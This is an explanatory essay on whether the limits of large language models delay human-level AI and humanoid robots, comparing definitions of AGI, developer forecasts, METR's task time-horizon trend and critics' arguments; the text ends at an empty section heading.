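# Do the limits of large language models delay human-level AI and humanoid robots? The dispute over industry timelines

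## What counts as human-level AI and as a general-purpose robot

Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do the range of intellectual work people can do. A general-purpose humanoid robot has a roughly human form and can do many manual jobs without anyone rebuilding or reprogramming it for each one. Leading AI developers expect human-level AI within a few years, and robot makers expect humanoids to follow in large numbers. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in August 2026 that the company would have a system he considers AGI before the end of the year, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimates that AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

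Critics reply that the large language models behind these promises are too unreliable, reason too narrowly and act too poorly on their own. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, expects no AGI this decade. Hassabis concedes much of this criticism. According to Tom's Guide, he told an interviewer in April 2026 that researchers still had to solve continuous learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. The two sides disagree about how long that will take, whether present methods can do it and, often without noticing, what AGI means.

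### How language models and agents work

A large language model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Its developers first train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in passages from a huge body of writing. For each prediction, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true next token more probable. This training lowers the average penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true token. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 50% and about 4.6 when p is 1%.

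Researchers disagree about what training a model to predict the next word can achieve. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that nobody can predict the next word well without grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so mastering language opens the way to an unlimited range of tasks. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the same training produces a program that is good at one thing, which companies then present as fit to do science and run social services. The training method alone cannot settle this disagreement, so the models have to be tested on tasks they were not trained on.

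Training a network to predict text teaches it to continue documents. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The checker may be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or a program that runs the model's code on a set of tests. Automatic checks are cheap to run, so developers can give a model far more of this practice in coding and mathematics than in work such as running a department.

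After training, developers freeze the weights and release the model. If a user corrects the model, the correction becomes part of the text it reads in that session, but the weights don't change. In a later session the correction is gone unless other software saved it and adds it to the text the model reads. Critics and developers both say models lack continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after training has ended.

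An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. A person sets a goal, and the software around the model, called the harness, passes the model that goal and a list of tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The model writes an action. The harness carries it out and adds the result, perhaps an error message, to a running record. The model reads the record and writes the next action, and these steps repeat until the model reports that the job is done or the budget runs out. An early mistake stays in the record, and later steps build on it. The model can read only so much text at once, so on a long job the harness has to summarise or drop older parts of the record.

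### Four ways to define AGI

The best-known definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Humans" could mean the best person at each task, an average person or one picked at random, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. OpenAI does not specify whether nursing, cooking and building count as work, so it is unclear whether AGI in this sense needs a body. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has the vaguer wording "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

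Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, requires less ability but sets a much stricter test. In the Google DeepMind podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he describes "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, so it needs no body. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole human range, including new physical theories and great symphonies. His test for minimal AGI has two stages. Examiners first give the system a large set of tasks on which they know how people typically perform, and it must pass every one. If it does, a team of people gets a month or two to find any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team may look inside the system. Legg counts the system as AGI, for practical purposes, only if they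 find no such task.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and forecasters with strong track records, needed a definition precise enough to forecast. The system must be on sale and must outperform the 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Because the definition excludes physical work, a system can meet it without a body.

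The institute's standard requires more skill than Legg's minimal AGI but is less strict about failures. The institute allows a system to fail a tenth of the tasks in each job, while Legg allows no failure that a diligent team can find. A system that could not count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram, one of the weaknesses Legg names, could therefore meet the institute's standard and still fail Legg's test.

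Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs two questions with itemised criteria. The easier one asks about what forecasters call "weakly general" AI. In an early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from person) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
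- score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

Unlike the criteria above, those for the harder question, on the "first general" AI system, include a physical task. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces them. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, do well on a broad exam and on interview-level coding problems, and control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions at least once.

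### One system, several verdicts

A system might finish most software projects that would take a skilled programmer a week, yet retain nothing from one project to the next and be unable to handle physical objects.

| Definition | Standard of comparison | Body needed? | Is the imagined system AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | "Humans", unspecified | Unclear | Not on coding alone; beyond that it depends on what counts as work |
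| Minimal AGI | What people can typically do | No | No: it cannot learn a job over time |
| Forecasting panel | 90th-percentile professional | No | No: coding is one occupation among many |
| Weakly general | Typical college-educated person | No | Possibly |
| First general | Tasks that at least some people can do | Yes | No: it cannot build the model car |

Legg's examiners would need about an afternoon to show that the system falls short, because he uses learning a new job as his example of something people do and current systems do badly. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the system's forgetfulness matters only if it makes the work worse, and its lack of hands does not matter. On Metaculus's harder question, the system fails because it has no hands, however good its code is. On the "weakly general" question, it might well learn the video game within one long session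 and then forget it, which the early wording appears to permit. But if its developers trained it on a large part of the web, they may be unable to show that it saw fewer than ten SAT exams, and it would fail on a technicality.

Suppose the system is also equally skilled at accounts, contracts and customer support, but still has no lasting memory and no hands. It comes out in December 2027, and nothing better appears for three years. A forecaster who predicted "AGI by the end of 2027" under the charter's definition, counting only desk work, would be right. One who made the same prediction under Metaculus's harder question would be wrong. A sceptic who predicted "no AGI before 2030" under Legg's definition would also be right, even though her forecast, as worded, contradicts the first forecaster's.

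Marcus's forecast of "not this decade" for AGI and Legg's even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 could both come true, because they define AGI differently. Marcus says he shares the definition Hassabis gave in January 2026, which covers all human cognitive abilities, up to Einstein's and Picasso's, and adds physical skill at the level of elite athletes. Legg told Google DeepMind's interviewer that he often asks people whose timelines differ from his what they mean, finds that they are using another definition, and sometimes agrees with them about what will happen.

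Expert survey results also depend on how the question is worded. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites surveys that give a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. The two descriptions are similar, but the dates are 69 years apart.

When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, the company suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to, Musser reports. Within two weeks Legg said it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Ben Goertzel, another early champion of the term, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His objection is serious if AGI means Hassabis's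 full human range, but it carries almost no weight under the charter's definition, which is close to doing ordinary work faster than people.

Some critics suspect that companies benefit from vague definitions of AGI. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* argues that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually justify the promise with a much lower bar. Hanna and Bender go further, arguing that definitions mostly serve the financial interests of whoever is building the system. They cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. Legg objected to a similar test, in which a system must turn a small stake into a million dollars, because a narrow trading program might pass it. The same objection applies to the profit threshold. Still, OpenAI's charter definition dates from 2018, years before there was any such product to sell, so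 the company did not write it to flatter Astra, though it can choose at each launch which reading of "most economically valuable work" to use.

A scale of generality would remove part of the problem, because forecasters would have to name a level along with a year, which few now do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, includes a five-level scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed in place of a choice between "narrow" and "general". Only the top level covers all human cognitive tasks in every domain.

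### Demonstrations, pilots and mass deployment

The definition of a general-purpose robot is less of a problem than the evidence people accept that a robot meets it. A humanoid shape is not enough, since a two-legged machine that can only carry one kind of box down one aisle is still single-purpose. Generality depends on manipulation, meaning grasping, moving and using objects, and on whether that skill works in places the robot has not seen. Legg's interviewer, Hannah Fry, mentioned an AGI test that would suit a humanoid well, in which it is trained as a chef and then put in a different kitchen.

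A demonstration shows a robot doing a task under conditions its maker chose. It proves that the task is possible but gives almost no information about how often the robot fails. A hypothetical robot that grasps an object correctly 95% of the time would complete 20 grasps in a row in about 36% of attempts, so its maker could film a flawless video in about three takes. On a production line that needs 500 grasps an hour, the same robot would fail about 25 times an hour. A demonstration may also hide teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, so that the skill shown is the operator's. The Ferrari criterion excludes teleoperation by requiring the robot to work autonomously, but it is still a demonstration test because it requires only one success.

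In a pilot, a customer puts a small number of robots to work on one or two tasks at a real site, usually with the maker's engineers nearby. A pilot can show how often the robots fail and how fast they work on those tasks at that site, but not what they would cost without the maker's help or whether they could soon switch to another job.

Mass deployment means that many customers each run thousands of robots, rely on them without the maker's staff present, and buy more because the robots do the work better or more cheaply than the alternative. Production figures are a poor measure of this because they count a humanoid bought for laboratory experiments the same as one that took over a night shift. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers built roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with 570,000 robotic arms.

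AGI could also exist before it is in practical use. At a conference in March 2024, Legg said that foundation models, the large general models on which developers build their products, might reach AGI "soon", while ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reported his view that practical deployment was "decades away", because AI first had to become cheaper and its use in robotics had to mature. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition partly accounts for this gap by requiring a product on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Minimal AGI has no price condition, so a system that cost fifty times a person's wage could satisfy Legg's examiners even though hardly any employer would have a reason to use it.

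## The developers' case for human-level AI within a few years

### What the developers now predict

Demis Hassabis has brought his date for AGI forward several times in a year. In December 2025 he told Axios that it could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide, and he gave the same range at Davos in January 2026. On a podcast in April he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. Around the start of June he told an audience at Stanford "2030 plus or minus a year", in Marcus's transcription. Later in the year he expected AGI within two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The earliest date in his forecast had moved from 2031 in January to 2028.

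Part of that shift may come from a change of target. In January Hassabis included the physical skill of elite athletes in his definition of AGI. Mint later gave his definition as the full cognitive range of the human brain, without mentioning the body. He may still include the body, but if he doesn't, the new date is for an easier goal. According to Tom's Guide, he also told Axios in May that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

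Shane Legg's forecast has hardly moved. He gave 2028 in an early podcast interview, Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, and put the odds at 50-50 by that year in a 2024 conference talk covered by ITPro Today. In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, which means 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI comes in 2028. Hassabis, his fellow DeepMind co-founder, now gives 2028 or 2029 for something very close to Legg's full AGI, two to six years earlier.

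In August, Sam Altman predicted AGI before the end of 2026, which is now only weeks away. At Amazon's re:Invent conference on December 1, he gave no date for AGI. He said that progress had accelerated in 2026, that he expected it to accelerate again, and that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard (2026). He also called OpenAI's next generation of models "the smartest thing in the universe", as quoted in TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026).

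OpenAI's target is easier to check. The company aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The target covers one occupation, so OpenAI could meet it without building what most definitions count as AGI.

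Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has asked the AI industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Amodei then wrote a second essay on what AI legislation should contain, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. He would have little reason to ask for any of this if he thought very capable AI was decades away.

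### Why they think the remaining gap is small

Hassabis explained much of the reasoning in January, in Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026). He thinks AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and lists continual learning, better memory, more selective use of the text a model can read at once, and better long-term planning as the likely ones. He thinks scaling up existing methods might supply them, though if pushed he would bet that it won't. He has no doubt that large models will be a key component of AGI, but leaves open whether they will be the only one.

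Researchers can work on a gap they have identified, and the big laboratories have the staff to try several approaches at once. But they can identify a gap without knowing when they will close it. Hassabis listed continual learning, memory and planning as gaps in January and again in April, when he added consistency. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents.

The developers also point to hard problems solved sooner than experts expected. Altman told the re:Invent audience that few people had expected AI to take on the hardest problems in mathematics. A few days earlier, Zvi had credited Claude and Levent Alpoge in *AI #196* with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859.

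The developers' case also depends on continued investment. AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, and *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express links that spending to hopes that one particular trend line will keep rising. Hassabis says that scaling still brings gains, although they are "a bit less than they were at the start". If returns shrink, developers need more money for each further step, and investors supply it partly because the line keeps rising. A pause in progress could therefore reduce the spending that progress depends on. There was no sign of this in late 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just had a blockbuster stock-market launch. Developers also expect AI to speed up AI research itself. The nonprofit METR estimates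 that this effect already accounts for most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace over a year.

METR also draws the trend line. Its staff of about 30 tests AI models in Berkeley, and it accepts free computing credits from the AI companies but no money.

### How METR measures task length

METR measures models by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts a model will complete half the time. METR keeps a running list of these time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

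METR first has experts in the relevant field do the tasks and records how long they take. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), combined 66 new short tasks with two collections called HCAST and RE-Bench. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the short tasks were single steps in a software developer's work and took between 1 and 30 seconds. RE-Bench tasks are so hard that most experts can only "make progress" on them in eight hours.

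Next, METR runs each model about eight times on every task, usually with the same harness, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A program decides whether each attempt succeeded. METR then has, for every task, a human time and the model's success rate, and it fits a logistic curve through these points:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the term (t/h)^β is 1 and p is one half, which is where METR measures the horizon.

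Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and β is 1. On a 4-hour task, t/h is 0.25, so the model succeeds 1/1.25 = 80% of the time. On a 64-hour task, t/h is 4, so it succeeds 1/5 = 20% of the time. Its 80% horizon is therefore 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in far less time, because the horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works. The model also fails some quick tasks and completes some very long ones, and the curve smooths over both.

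### From 30 seconds to a working week

The values below come from several tables, and METR changed its set of tasks along the way, adding longer ones in its January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). A correction two months later lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are a little high. Most of the other values come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information.

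| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | About 30 seconds | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | METR |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Lee |
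| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | Faisal |

METR's original paper estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a possible faster doubling time of four months, or 8-fold growth a year. The January 2026 revision gave 89 days for the period since 2024, or about 17-fold a year. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November 2026 update, or about 10-fold a year.

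The answer depends heavily on the starting year and the choice of tasks, as METR acknowledges. It also depends on estimates of how long people take, because in the January revision METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to double the previous record within two months, but METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to Lee, David Rein of METR insisted that "extremely noisy" was no exaggeration. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

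Later results make an artefact less likely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025. At a seven-month doubling time, the best model of September 2026 would have had a horizon of about six hours. The reported figure for Astra is more than six times that, although it comes from a different set of tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay from early 2026, describes a forecaster's median guess of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Astra reached roughly 40 hours in September.

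### Running the trend forward

The extrapolated time to reach a target length is the number of doublings between the current horizon and the target, multiplied by the doubling time. Going from 16 hours to a 40-hour working week is a factor of 2.5, or 1.32 doublings, which takes a little over five months at four months per doubling.

| Target task | Doublings from 16 hours | Months at a 4-month doubling | Months at a 7-month doubling |
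|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 1.3 | 5 | 9 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.4 | 14 | 24 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |

Counting from METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, 40-hour tasks would come within reach in August 2026 at the faster rate and in December at the slower one. Astra's reported result in September falls between these dates, closer to the first. Year-long tasks would come within reach in the summer of 2028 at the faster rate and the spring of 2030 at the slower one. Hassabis's dates for AGI fall in the same period.

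The starting point is less certain than the arithmetic. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had when it tested Mythos. To locate the 50% point, it needs some tasks that a model mostly completes and others that it mostly fails, but most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model solves nearly all of them, the results are also consistent with a much higher 50% point. If the true value for Mythos was 30 hours, the 40-hour task was less than two months away at the faster rate. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at that rate.

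In November METR published a test with longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, so the Astra figure is no longer at the very limit of what the test can measure. The figure still depends partly on estimates of how long people would need.

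### From a long software task to human level

If the faster trend holds and a model in 2028 has an even chance of completing a software task that would take an expert a year, that alone would not make it AGI under Legg's definition or the forecasting panel's. Forecasting AGI from that result requires several further assumptions.

One assumption in the developers' case is that success at software predicts success at other intellectual work. METR's original measure used only tasks from software engineering and research, and METR notes that AI ability varies greatly between types of task. In 2025 it tried a similar method on other areas, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, but much of the data was less robust. Critics such as Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, add that a 50% success rate is a low bar even for software.

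The forecaster must also assume that test tasks resemble parts of a job. METR itself has listed the differences, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgements. No task involves working with or against other agents, few involve scarce resources, and very few penalize mistakes. A year-long project at work usually involves all of these, and its goals may change halfway through. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real research than the METR trend implies.

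The developers' case also assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Developers can train these abilities with reinforcement learning wherever a program can check the result. Training a model to choose a research direction is harder, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

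METR tested this weakness in November by asking models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These were first measurements, so they can't show whether judgement has stopped improving. But the results are relevant to OpenAI's March 2028 target, then sixteen months away, because designing useful tests is an ordinary part of an AI researcher's work.

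## The case that language models will not reach human level soon

Critics of the industry's timelines can accept every point on METR's chart, and agree that models are improving fast on tasks a program can score, but still hold that human-level AI needs something the models lack. They disagree about what that is. Some think language models are the wrong kind of system, while others think they are a sound start but need years more research. A third group expects great ability soon but slow effects on the economy. A result that refutes one of these views may not refute the others.

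### The argument most critics share

Most critics rely on some of these four premises:

- A language model produces its output from statistics it learned in training, and nothing inside it dependably checks whether the output is true.
- Its skill falls off as a task moves away from its training data.
- It learns nothing lasting from use, because developers freeze its weights before release.
- Training a bigger model on more data with more computing power does not cure these weaknesses.

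The premise about checking follows from how the models are trained. A model trained to predict text learns what people tend to write in a given context, and a plausible falsehood can fit that context as well as a fact. Reinforcement learning adds a checker, but only during training.

The premise about scale matters most. Without it, the other three are a list of defects that the next model might not have.

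Even if all four claims are true, they show only that language models will stop short of human level if developers keep building and enlarging them as they do now. A critic who says human-level AI won't come soon must also argue that the missing part will take a long time to find, or that developers can't add it to existing models. Hassabis accepts much of the list and still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.

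### The wrong kind of system

Yann LeCun won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. He left Meta to build "world models", which predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action, at his own company, AMI Labs, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He still rejected language models after the release of GPT-6 Astra, telling an audience at Sciences Po in Paris on September 16, 2026 that they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

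LeCun argues that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI, partly because a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight alone as the largest models get from nearly all the text publicly available online. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his calculation in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. Large models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which makes 60 to 90 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which makes 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes.

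However, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One second of a child's view of a room is almost identical to the next, while writers leave most such repetition out of text. Children born blind take in far less data and still develop ordinary intelligence. Leading models now also train on images, so an argument about the limits of text alone does not cover everything developers do.

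LeCun's better evidence is what machines still can't do. In Seoul on October 12, he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). The comparison leaves out the teenager's sixteen years of earlier experience, but LeCun could reply that this experience provides the world model he wants machines to have.

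His alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A system that tries to predict every pixel of the next video frame wastes computation on unpredictable details, such as the flutter of leaves. A JEPA instead converts its input into a compact internal summary and predicts the summary of what comes next. If it also takes a proposed action as input, it can compare the likely results of several actions and choose one. A known problem in training is that a network can predict perfectly without learning anything by giving every scene the same summary, so designers have to add a rule that forces the summaries to differ.

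LeCun concedes that language models do well at coding and mathematics, which he describes as predictable sequences. This limits what his argument can show about when AGI will arrive. The forecasting panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so a system might meet it while knowing very little about the physical world. LeCun would then be right about driving and folding laundry, and the developers would be right about AGI as the panel defines it. His argument rules out this possibility only if office work depends on physical understanding. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks language is enough, told Musser that people can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics, whereas a language model has no clean division between its language and its reasoning.

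In an earlier podcast interview, LeCun went further and said language models have gigantic memory and retrieval but do not invent new solutions, according to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*. If a language model correctly proved something nobody had proved before, that would count against his claim, because it could not have retrieved the proof.

Gary Marcus's main objection to language models is that they are unreliable. He wants neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older methods such as explicit rules and logic. The symbolic part can then check the neural network's answers, a dependable check that he thinks language models lack. In his predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that agents had not proved reliable and that faith in scaling as a route to AGI had dissipated. He did not change his mind when Astra came out. On September 6 he estimated that it might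 meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

Some of the industry's successes also support Marcus's design. When a language model writes a proof in a formal language and a program checks each line, the two form a neurosymbolic system. Developers can add checkers to models they already have, so if this approach spreads, Marcus could be right about what AI needs but wrong about how long human-level AI will take.

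François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, distinguishes skill from intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Skill alone proves little, because a developer can produce it with training data. He looks for fluid intelligence, the ability to handle a problem one has not prepared for. Joscha Bach, a veteran AGI researcher, holds a similar view. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and learn much better.

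*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted Chollet's remark, made on a podcast in 2024, that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. Language models did badly on his puzzles at the time. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, with the same harness that other models use, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Greg Kamradt, who runs the ARC Prize Foundation, called this a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently the model learned, as Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so the result counts against any claim that language models have no fluid intelligence. The foundation doesn't treat the score as proof of AGI, because the test uses closed,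 deterministic environments with fixed goals.

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model trained on text learns what a person would say. An animal, by contrast, learns what will happen by acting, seeing the result and adjusting throughout its life. Developers now train models in a similar way on tasks with automatic checks, but the learning stops when the model is released.

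Sutton and Marcus both think language models are the wrong approach, but they recommend nearly opposite remedies. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. He objects to enlarging a store of human text, but not to scale itself. Marcus, by contrast, wants more built-in structure.

### The right start with research missing

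Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He expected agents to come from language models, but thought researchers would need years to develop the missing abilities, including continual learning and using a computer well.

Karpathy soon changed his mind about agents. In October 2025 he had said "they just don't work", but during December he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand to leaving about 80% to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He still told programmers to watch the models closely, because they make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking. In February 2026 he said that agents had become reliable but still needed human direction and judgement, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now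 that AI agents actually work*. By October he was writing that a "small sliver of professionals" could see "the curve going vertical", as quoted in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years*.

Karpathy's experience weakens his estimate of a decade but doesn't refute it. Agents went from useless to indispensable for him in about two months, which suggests that he and others misjudge how much work remains. But the improvement came in coding, where results are easiest to check, and the agents he uses still don't retain what they learn from his corrections.

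Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own laboratory, told Patel in November 2025 that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and solves every contest problem. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has a better career. Sutskever thinks that models generalise much worse than people do and that more practice will not make them like the second student. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to twenty years.

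Five years from that interview is 2030, close to Hassabis's date. Nobody can measure how long an undiscovered idea will take to find, so forecasters in this group can change their dates a lot on modest evidence, as Patel did. In early 2026 he would have put superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best human experts in every field, at least the better part of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). One of his reasons is progress in fields with checkable answers, and he thinks AI research will follow the same path. If he is wrong about that, his new date loses much of its support.

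### Fast ability and slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which moves only as fast as people and institutions change their habits. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and work routines around it. In medicine or aviation, where mistakes can do serious harm, regulators and managers will want evidence of reliability before they hand decisions to AI.

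This view is compatible with continued improvement in language models. A laboratory could meet Legg's test for minimal AGI in 2028, and Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that most workplaces looked much the same in 2032. Their argument would be weaker if AI systems could do the slow work of adoption themselves, for example by rewriting a firm's old software and training its staff.

Karpathy's estimates of AI use fit this case. Business Today reports his estimate that some six billion people have barely used a language model, while about 20 million use the best ones professionally for programming and mathematics. He says most professionals still see only modest gains. These are one person's estimates, and they would also fit the early stage of very rapid adoption.

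Ege Erdil, a researcher known for slower forecasts, puts the median date for full automation at 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Yet he expects AI to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, in 2027, and gives about a 20% chance that AI will outdo any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in that conversation, puts that chance above 50%.

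### Objections to the idea of AGI

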